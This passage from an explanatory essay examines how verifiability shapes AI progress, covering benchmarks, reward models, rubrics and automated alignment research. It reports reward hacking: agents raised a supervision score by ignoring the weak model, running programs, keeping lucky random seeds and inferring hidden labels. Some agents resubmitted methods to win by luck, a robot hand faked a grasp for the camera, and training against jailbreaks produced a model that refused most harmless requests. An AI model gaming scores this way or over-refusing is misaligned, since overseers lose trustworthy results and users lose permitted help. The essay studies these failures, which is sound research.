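A machine can also use a test to search for the solution to a single problem that nobody has solved. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that does this. The user supplies a simple program that solves the problem badly and a function that scores any program. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It selects some earlier programs and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
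2. A language model proposes a change to one of the programs.
3. The scoring function runs the changed program and returns its score.
4. The new program goes into the database, from which later rounds can select it.

One problem was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which Novikov and colleagues call the first improvement on Strassen's method for this case in 56 years. A computer can check such a method exactly by multiplying out the algebra. Saving one multiplication adds up because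 programs multiply large matrices by repeatedly splitting them into blocks.

The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. The team acknowledges that AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand.

Writing the scoring function can be a large part of the job. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it towards valid solutions. Like Simon's architect, they learned some of their requirements by looking at results that lacked them. A diagram in *AlphaEvolve* assigns the "What?" to people and the "How?" to the machine, as if people already knew what they wanted.

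### Progress with and without a test

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of a few dozen research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, seem to confirm Wei's law. The hardest problems can take a specialist several days. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for that model.

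The last score comes from a corrected version of the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* dates the correction to June. A model is unlikely to match a wrong answer key, so the earlier scores were probably too low. If a third of the original Tier 4 problems were unsolvable, scores of 5% and 38% on the full set would be 7.5% and 57% on the sound problems. The correction therefore explains only part of the rise.

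OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems. That access does not seem to be a better explanation, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those problems, compared with 55% of the ones that Epoch AI had kept back.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that no program can reliably check. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 projects by professional freelancers, including floor plans, advertisements and 3D models of jewellery. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. An evaluator compares the AI's work with the professional's and judges whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on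 38, or 15.8%. The same model scored 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's table.

This gap is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of checkability, because the two kinds of work differ in many other ways. For example, a freelance project may require graphics programs that AI agents operate badly. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* classified the early failures and found that 17.6% involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, while 35.7% involved incomplete work such as truncated videos. A program could detect many of these faults, so the agents failed even at parts of the work that are easy to check.

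Models have improved quickly at other work that people judge. For GDPval, OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's document or presentation with a professional's without knowing which is which, and *GDPval* (2025) notes that they often consider style, format and relevance as well as correctness. In September 2025, Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that the win rate of OpenAI's models had risen from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time in the same tests. By December, Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) was discussing a rate of 70.9%.

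Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In February 2026, AI failed every task that an Epoch researcher tried to hand over. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The second test used more tasks and gave credit for partial success, so the two results don't show how fast the models improved. A client may also have no use for a report that meets only two thirds of its requirements.

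Conversely, a test with an answer key isn't always close to being solved. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, has an answer key, but the best score in OpenAI's table is 65.0%.

### Progress that nobody measures

Wei supports his law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. But this weakens his evidence, because it leaves very few benchmarks for hard-to-verify tasks to compare against. If models had improved as much at writing condolence letters as at algebra, researchers would have good records only of the improvement in algebra.

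Measuring success at goals for which no test can be written takes a lot of human work. Three evaluators judge each project in the Remote Labor Index, so testing one model on all 240 projects takes 720 judgements. Scale Labs says this makes it difficult to test new agents often.

An all-or-nothing standard can also hide progress, because a floor plan that goes from useless to nearly acceptable still counts as a failure. The evaluators therefore also compare different agents' work, and these comparisons showed steady improvement while the success rate was still close to zero.

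Other changes can exaggerate progress. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150 and a second agent that criticised its work before people saw it. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from the larger budget and the critic.

A good test clearly helps, since RLVR and AlphaEvolve can't run without one. But to show that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, someone would have to measure verifiability and compare tasks that are otherwise alike.

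### Recognising what one cannot define

Minsky asked only for a way to recognise a solution, not for a written definition of one. Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such knowledge tacit. His example in *The Tacit Dimension* is that we can recognise a face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. He added that the police can get at some of this knowledge by having a witness who can't describe a face pick the right nose and mouth from a collection of pictures, then assembling a good likeness from the pieces.

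Evaluators of freelance work rely on similar knowledge. They only decide whether a reasonable client would accept a submitted floor plan instead of the professional's, and their instructions don't define a good one. Scale Labs reports that they agree 94.4% of the time.

This figure is weaker evidence of a shared ability than it seems. If two people each accepted a random 2.5% of projects, they would agree 95% of the time, because both would nearly always say no. Agreement is informative only when a fair number of cases could plausibly be accepted or rejected. Maintainers in METR's study often rejected code that their own projects had merged, which shows how much experts can differ on such cases.

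A person who can recognise good work but can't define it still can't look at a million candidates. Researchers get around this in three main ways, each of which replaces the person's judgement with something else.

### Learning from comparisons

One approach is to collect a person's choices between pairs of candidates and train a reward model to predict them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A formula that rewards backflips is hard to write, but most people can recognize a backflip.

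A person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and chose the better one each time. The computer trained a reward model to give each clip a score such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If clip A scores 1 point more than clip B, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points more, 88%. The robot practised to earn higher scores while the person compared clips of its newer attempts. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach it a backflip.

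Companies now train chatbots with the same basic method. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with a small language model that had no training in conversation. They gave it 5,000 ordinary chat requests and used a reward model's scores to reward its answers. They measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model on AlpacaEval, a standard set of requests. This win rate, adjusted for the length of the answers, rose from 4.3% to 61.2%.

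The judge in this measurement was another language model. If the judge and the reward model share a bias that people don't have, the score will overstate the improvement.

The new substitute is a prediction of what people will choose, which differs from their actual choices and may differ even more from what they want. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The reward model had learned the person's preferences correctly, but the person had judged from a misleading view. Gao and colleagues found that optimising against a reward model for too long can also make the results worse.

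### Splitting a judgement into a checklist

A rubric is a list of things a good answer should do or avoid. A language model can check each item, and a program can add up the points. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health.

Suppose a parent asks what to give a small child with a fever. A rubric might award 5 points for asking the child's age, 5 for explaining when to get urgent help and 3 for plain language, and deduct 8 for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for children. An answer that meets only the first two items and doesn't recommend aspirin scores 10 of 13 points, or 77%. One that meets all three but recommends aspirin scores 5 of 13, or 38%. Judging whether an answer mentions urgent help is much easier than judging how good the answer is.

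Developers can also use these scores as rewards in training. Wing VC, an investment firm, reports that researchers at Scale AI improved HealthBench results this way by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's overall score, so a score of 30 would become about 39. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so the result partly reflects training models on the same kind of checklist used to test them.

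The two measures can also show different amounts of progress. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's FrontierMath score rose by 14.6 points, but its HealthBench Professional score rose by only 2.9 points, from 60.5% to 63.4%. Another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the HealthBench Professional answers. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to meet an item on the list.

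A rubric replaces the goal with a list of requirements, and a model gets no credit for doing anything that isn't on the list. Some requirements may be missing because the request used to write the list doesn't mention them. *Veritas* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund a customer. The company's policy also requires the agent to ask for confirmation first and to report the refund afterwards, but the task description mentions neither. A checker based on the description alone would accept a refund that breaks the policy.

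An answer may also satisfy every item on a checklist without being good. A letter of condolence can mention the dead person's kindness, offer help and avoid clichés, and still sound cold. Adding "sounds warm" to the list would leave the language model to make the judgement the list was meant to replace.

Some judgements that once seemed to need a person can be automated. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a verifier that agrees with people about whether an agent has completed a computer task as often as people agree with each other. It hardly ever accepts failed attempts, while two earlier verifiers did so at least 45% and 22% of the time. Giving the earlier verifiers a better language model helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from the design. An AI agent built a verifier 70% as good as the experts' in 5% of the time they took, but it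 struggled to find the most important design decisions by itself. The people who built the better verifier had to work out how they judged, which is a form of explication.

### Training on something else

Developers can also train a model on tasks that a program can check and hope the skill carries over. A person who has learned to check each step of a proof may also write a more careful report, and perhaps the same is true of language models.

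The skill carries over between similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training a model on 1,700 programming tasks with hidden tests. Its scores on six other programming benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. The 20-point gain came from a benchmark with only 20 tasks, where the model went from solving one to five. All six benchmarks are about programming, so they don't show whether the model also improved at anything hard to check.

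Yin and colleagues tested a longer jump. They trained their small model on 5,000 competition maths problems with an answer key, and then measured its conversation. The table also includes the model that they trained on chat requests with a reward model, and Arena-Hard, a second set of requests:

| Training | Maths problems solved (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
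| Maths with an answer key | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Maths training produced 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval and 71% of its gain on Arena-Hard, which is a lot for a model that practised no conversation. Some of this may reflect how badly the untrained model answered, since a chatbot that already converses well would have less to gain. But not every kind of training helps, since simply imitating 5,000 worked maths solutions left the AlpacaEval score at 5.2%, and imitating 5,000 conversations left it at 2.6%.

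Training on more questions with answer keys didn't close the gap. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many of these questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

More surprisingly, the model trained on chat requests, without an answer key, solved almost as many maths problems as the one trained on maths. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning. So at least for small models, a learned judgement can train skills for which an exact test exists, which one would not expect from Wei's law. The answer key still helped slightly more on the hardest competition problems, where the maths-trained model solved 14.3% and the chat-trained one 11.7%.

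This method replaces the goal with different tasks. The model may excel at those tasks and still fail at the goal, and nobody can find out without a way to judge the goal itself. Yin and colleagues could measure how much skill carried over only because they had a judge for conversation.

### Leaving the judgement to people

The makers of the Remote Labor Index tried to replace their human evaluators with an AI judge. It opens the work of the agent and of the professional, inspects both, and decides whether a client would accept the agent's version. They adjusted its threshold until it accepted about as much of the work of four earlier models as people had, which was 3.3%. It was then far too generous to two newer models:

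| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One project called for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good one, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A person can see this by opening the 3D file, but the AI judge often can't, because it is bad at operating the same professional software that the agents struggle with. The judge's good results on the earlier models didn't reveal this weakness, because its makers had chosen the threshold to produce those results.

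The AI judge did put the models in nearly the right order, so the Center for AI Safety considers it useful for tracking relative progress. But that ranking doesn't help a client decide whether to pay for a particular floor plan.

Some goals are met only if a particular person is satisfied, which is a stronger reason to ask that person than accuracy. A reward model can only predict whether a customer will like her ring, while her own opinion decides it. The evaluators of freelance work have less authority because they judge on behalf of an imaginary reasonable client, and the real clients never saw the AI's work. Leaving the decision to people therefore avoids using a substitute for the goal only if the goal is their own.

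Human judgement is too slow for most training. One of Yin and colleagues' training runs produced and scored about 61,000 answers in about three hours. A person who spent a minute on each would need more than 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. People are also inconsistent, get tired and can be fooled by answers that only look good. A company that insists on human judgement for every result may have to accept a worse one because nobody had time to look at the alternatives.

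One compromise is to use machine judgement during the work and human judgement at the end. In the later tests for the Remote Labor Index, a critic agent reviewed each project as a demanding client would, and the working agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results, and the evaluators only had to look at the final version. But if the critic can't open a 3D file properly, the working agent may spend its budget improving pictures of the 3D model instead of the model itself.

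## Can open-ended research be turned into gradable problems?

Researchers often can't say in advance what a good result would look like, so it seems impossible to write a test for research. AI companies still want to hand more research to AI systems, including research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. One approach is to replace part of a research goal with an outcome-gradable problem, meaning one whose results a computer can score.

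One goal of alignment research is to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. If a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can follow, the person who approves or rejects the code will sometimes be wrong, and training on those decisions may teach the model to please the person instead of writing good code. There is no obvious way to test a new method of supervision for such systems, because people would have to recognise good work that is beyond them, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need the method.

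### Training a strong model on weak labels

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a substitute problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the more capable system. The small model labels some examples, for instance by choosing the better of two answers, and gets some of them wrong. The researchers train the large model on these labels and measure the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

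PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the test right, and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 65% right after training on the weak model's labels, the PGR is (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model trained on the weak model's labels does no better than the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would after training on correct labels.

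A student can do better than its teacher if it already knows a lot about the subject and the labels mainly show it which question to answer. A student that copies all of its teacher's mistakes gets a PGR of 0.

Experimenters can calculate the PGR for this substitute only because they know the correct labels, which nobody knows in the situation it represents. A small language model may also make different mistakes from a person judging work they don't fully understand. A high PGR alone therefore doesn't show that a method would help people supervise a more capable system.

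### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt at Anthropic to automate research on this problem. The weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) and the strong one about 4 billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was better.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours across all agents. They proposed methods, wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. They couldn't see the correct labels, but a server returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. Their best PGR was 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the example above, the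 strong model would get 79.4% of the test right with a PGR of 0.97, and 64.6% with a PGR of 0.23.

The researchers set the criterion for grading results but let the agents choose their own methods. In earlier trials, agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training examples, did help. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without such starting points quickly settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR.

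One of the agents' simpler methods trained the strong model on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. A more elaborate method reached 0.93, partly by using a check that needs no labels. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B should still prefer A when their order is swapped, so the method adjusted the strong model to make confident choices that didn't depend on the order.

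The two people only tuned existing methods and had far fewer hours, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The agents could also submit predictions for the same test as often as they liked, and 0.97 is the best of many scores, so luck probably raised it somewhat. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference from 0.23, since the winning method also worked on other data.

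### Do the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied the two most successful methods to judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not change the methods. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human baseline. The other achieved 0.75 on maths but made the programming results worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could judge before training, and that model was much worse at judging programs than maths.

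They also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the system Anthropic uses to train its products. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own predictions, and corrects the labels accordingly. It improved the results by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post its PGR was 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would have done.

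Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was that they asked the model for its opinion too crudely, as a choice between A and B without any reasoning. They also observed that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data, which may be the more important explanation. The agents were searching for a high PGR on two small models, and that criterion didn't favour methods that would work on a large one.

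### Unforeseen ways to raise the score

The agents also found ways to get a high score without solving the intended problem. In maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. In programming, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents repeated the training with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out some of the hidden labels from changes in their score.

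Running a program is a sensible way to judge it if the only goal is correct code. It defeats the purpose here because the weak model stands in for people who supervise work they can't check. The PGR can't reflect this difference, since it depends only on how many predictions are right.

The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to exploit, but none of them predicted these tricks. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was very low, about ten in hundreds of hours. Unfamiliar test problems from the same field didn't expose the shortcuts, because they contained the same patterns that the agents had found in the maths and programming data. The researchers detected the tricks by examining what the agents had done, and disqualified the results.

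Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. This conclusion fits Minsky's view of where most of the effort goes. Their experiment supports it for this problem, which they chose because it had a single objective score, but can't show how much of alignment research has the same bottleneck.

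### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a follow-up with more safeguards in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of undesirable behaviour that had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce it by retraining a small model. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each method could use one graphics processor for about 30 minutes.

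The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. On each, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of the n shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore can't get a good score if it neglects one benchmark.

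Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, so it couldn't rewrite its reasons after seeing the result. Another AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). These figures come from a version of the paper with a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chosen methods still worked when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

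A separate experiment supports the decision to use several benchmarks. When agents optimised only one benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Agents that optimised a single benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful, found methods that made the model refuse too much. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

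The check for lost capabilities was weaker than the other safeguards. It rejected a method only if the model's score on a test of maths, knowledge or instruction-following fell by a statistically significant amount, roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check could rule out a collapse, but it could miss a loss of 10 points, which a company might not accept in a product.

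The researchers also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring system caught.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and Chen and colleagues implemented each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

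The people never saw any results, while the agents tried around 150 methods per failure and learned from each one. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, though some might have with a little adjustment. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison of people and agents. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

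They also compared 30 searches that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. This is better evidence that the agents didn't need a person's idea to start from, at least when they had a score and a survey of earlier research. It doesn't show that the agents could have chosen the failures or the benchmarks.

### An audit as a second measure

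The researchers checked the benchmarks against Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents a new scenario, talks to the model under test, and tries to provoke the undesirable behaviour. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Nobody had used these ratings to choose the methods in the main experiment, and the agents' methods improved the ratings for almost every failure.

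For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from different parts of the ranking:

| Method's position in the benchmark ranking | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in the audit came between the untrained model and a middling method. The winner did little or no better than the middling method in the audit, although its benchmark score was higher. Goodhart's law would explain this if the last gains exploit peculiarities of the benchmarks. But there may also be a limit to how safe small models can become, or the improvement may continue too slowly to show in eight audited methods. Chen and colleagues leave the question open. The audit also has weaknesses of its own, because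 the same language model was both auditor and judge.

In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the agent's best data closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is harder to interpret because the agent was optimising directly for the audit.

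Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and their benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Agents also have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark because nobody has noticed it.

### Research questions without a score

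In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions without a score to optimise. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The original papers' human authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

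They scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments, without human help beyond some logistics. This surprised most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. had asked for predictions. The human authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

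The agents failed mainly at judging what the experiments showed and what to do next. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a first test gave some positive results. The other made a few unsuccessful small-scale attempts to detect changed data and argued that the general approach couldn't work. The author who reviewed its paper called this "a huge leap".

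The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human authors later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Such AI reviews may not be accurate enough to serve as the missing score. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how accurate the reviews were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about them. One external AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

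Two papers are a very small sample. The human authors also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team's leading members disclosed that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested with different software on one of the questions, failed in similar ways, so the cause was probably not a fault in the original software.

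The agents in the August study were also based on Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference between the two outcomes can't come from the model. The agents working on alignment failures received a score for each short experiment and could drop an idea when its score was low. Those working on the two papers had to decide for themselves whether an experiment was informative and whether an idea deserved another attempt. Other differences, such as the number of agents and the difficulty of the questions, may also have contributed.

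### The argument from fuzzy tasks

In May 2026, between Anthropic's two studies, Bowkis and colleagues argued that automating alignment research could mislead people about the safety of an AI system, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their argument uses a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, one of the April study's researchers. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear evaluation criteria that experts agree on, while fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, don't.

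Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with those where human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether. Individual errors like this needn't stop a science, because later experiments can expose them.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps align the next. Before people deploy a new system, they need an overall estimate of the probability that it is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. According to Bowkis and colleagues, producing this estimate involves at least two tasks that are fuzzy and hard to supervise.

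One open-ended research problem is deciding what the available measurements show. Researchers can't put a very capable system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the new system.

The other task is combining the evidence. Suppose scheming initially seems as likely as not, and each favourable paper is twice as likely to appear if the system isn't scheming. Ten independent papers then give odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, against scheming, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption and would have come out the same way, they provide no more evidence than one paper, so the odds are only 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%. The overall estimate can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 300 even if each paper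 is sound.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these problems too, but expect them to be worse when AI systems do the research. Some mistakes survive training for human approval, and agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as giving a file a name that reveals a secret test to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, and they can write more papers than people have time to check. Agents may later invent the measures that other agents optimise, so that a flaw in one measure affects all the research that uses it.

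In most fields, people can discover such errors when something fails and try again. In alignment, the failure that reveals a mistake might be the deployment of a dangerous system. The argument depends heavily on this premise. As Bowkis and colleagues say, misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so for now researchers can still learn from failures. They are concerned about systems beyond human level, for which one undetected mistake might be too many.

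The experiments support parts of this argument. Wen and colleagues failed to foresee how agents would exploit a measure they had carefully designed, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support. But people noticed these errors. The two rejected papers were far from compelling, and one of the reviewers' main complaints was that they were hard to read. None of these experiments directly tests whether errors accumulate unnoticed. That is difficult to test because someone has to know about the errors to count them.

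### What gradable problems could contribute

Anthropic's researchers don't claim that all of alignment research is gradable. Wen and colleagues argue that handing well-specified problems to agents would free people to work on the vaguer ones that most need human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite the argument about fuzzy tasks and add that their own work is comparatively safe to automate because they judge methods by benchmarks chosen in advance.

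The costs support the first claim. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers earned $150. But people still had to prepare the problems. For each candidate benchmark, the team checked about 25 examples and 25 of a model's responses by hand to see whether the labels were right and whether the benchmark provoked the intended behaviour. This is validation work, as is deciding what success on ten benchmarks means for a model's safety. Automating the search may leave people more time for such judgements, but it also produces more results to judge.

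Anthropic's more ambitious suggestion is that if agents discovered a method of weak-to-strong supervision that works across many fields, people could use it to train agents to evaluate fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project. Work on a gradable problem would then help with tasks that nobody can write a test for. The PGR of 0.94 on maths is encouraging, but the 0.47 on programming and the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that no such general method exists yet.

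Even if a method succeeded in all these trials, nobody could directly check that it carried over to tasks that people can't judge. Bowkis and colleagues say that people would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to judge the results. One proposal is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until a person only has to settle one point. But some of the smaller questions may still be fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing versions of this approach can't properly combine answers whose uncertainties are related.

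They do suggest testing such methods on tasks that experts can judge well but other people can't. Researchers could give non-experts the method and see whether their verdicts move closer to the experts'. Researchers could also use finished research whose results the AI system hasn't seen. Unlike the original weak-to-strong problem, a test of this kind would involve real human supervisors and their actual mistakes. Anyone who then used the method on a system more capable than every expert would still have to assume that the method continued to work.
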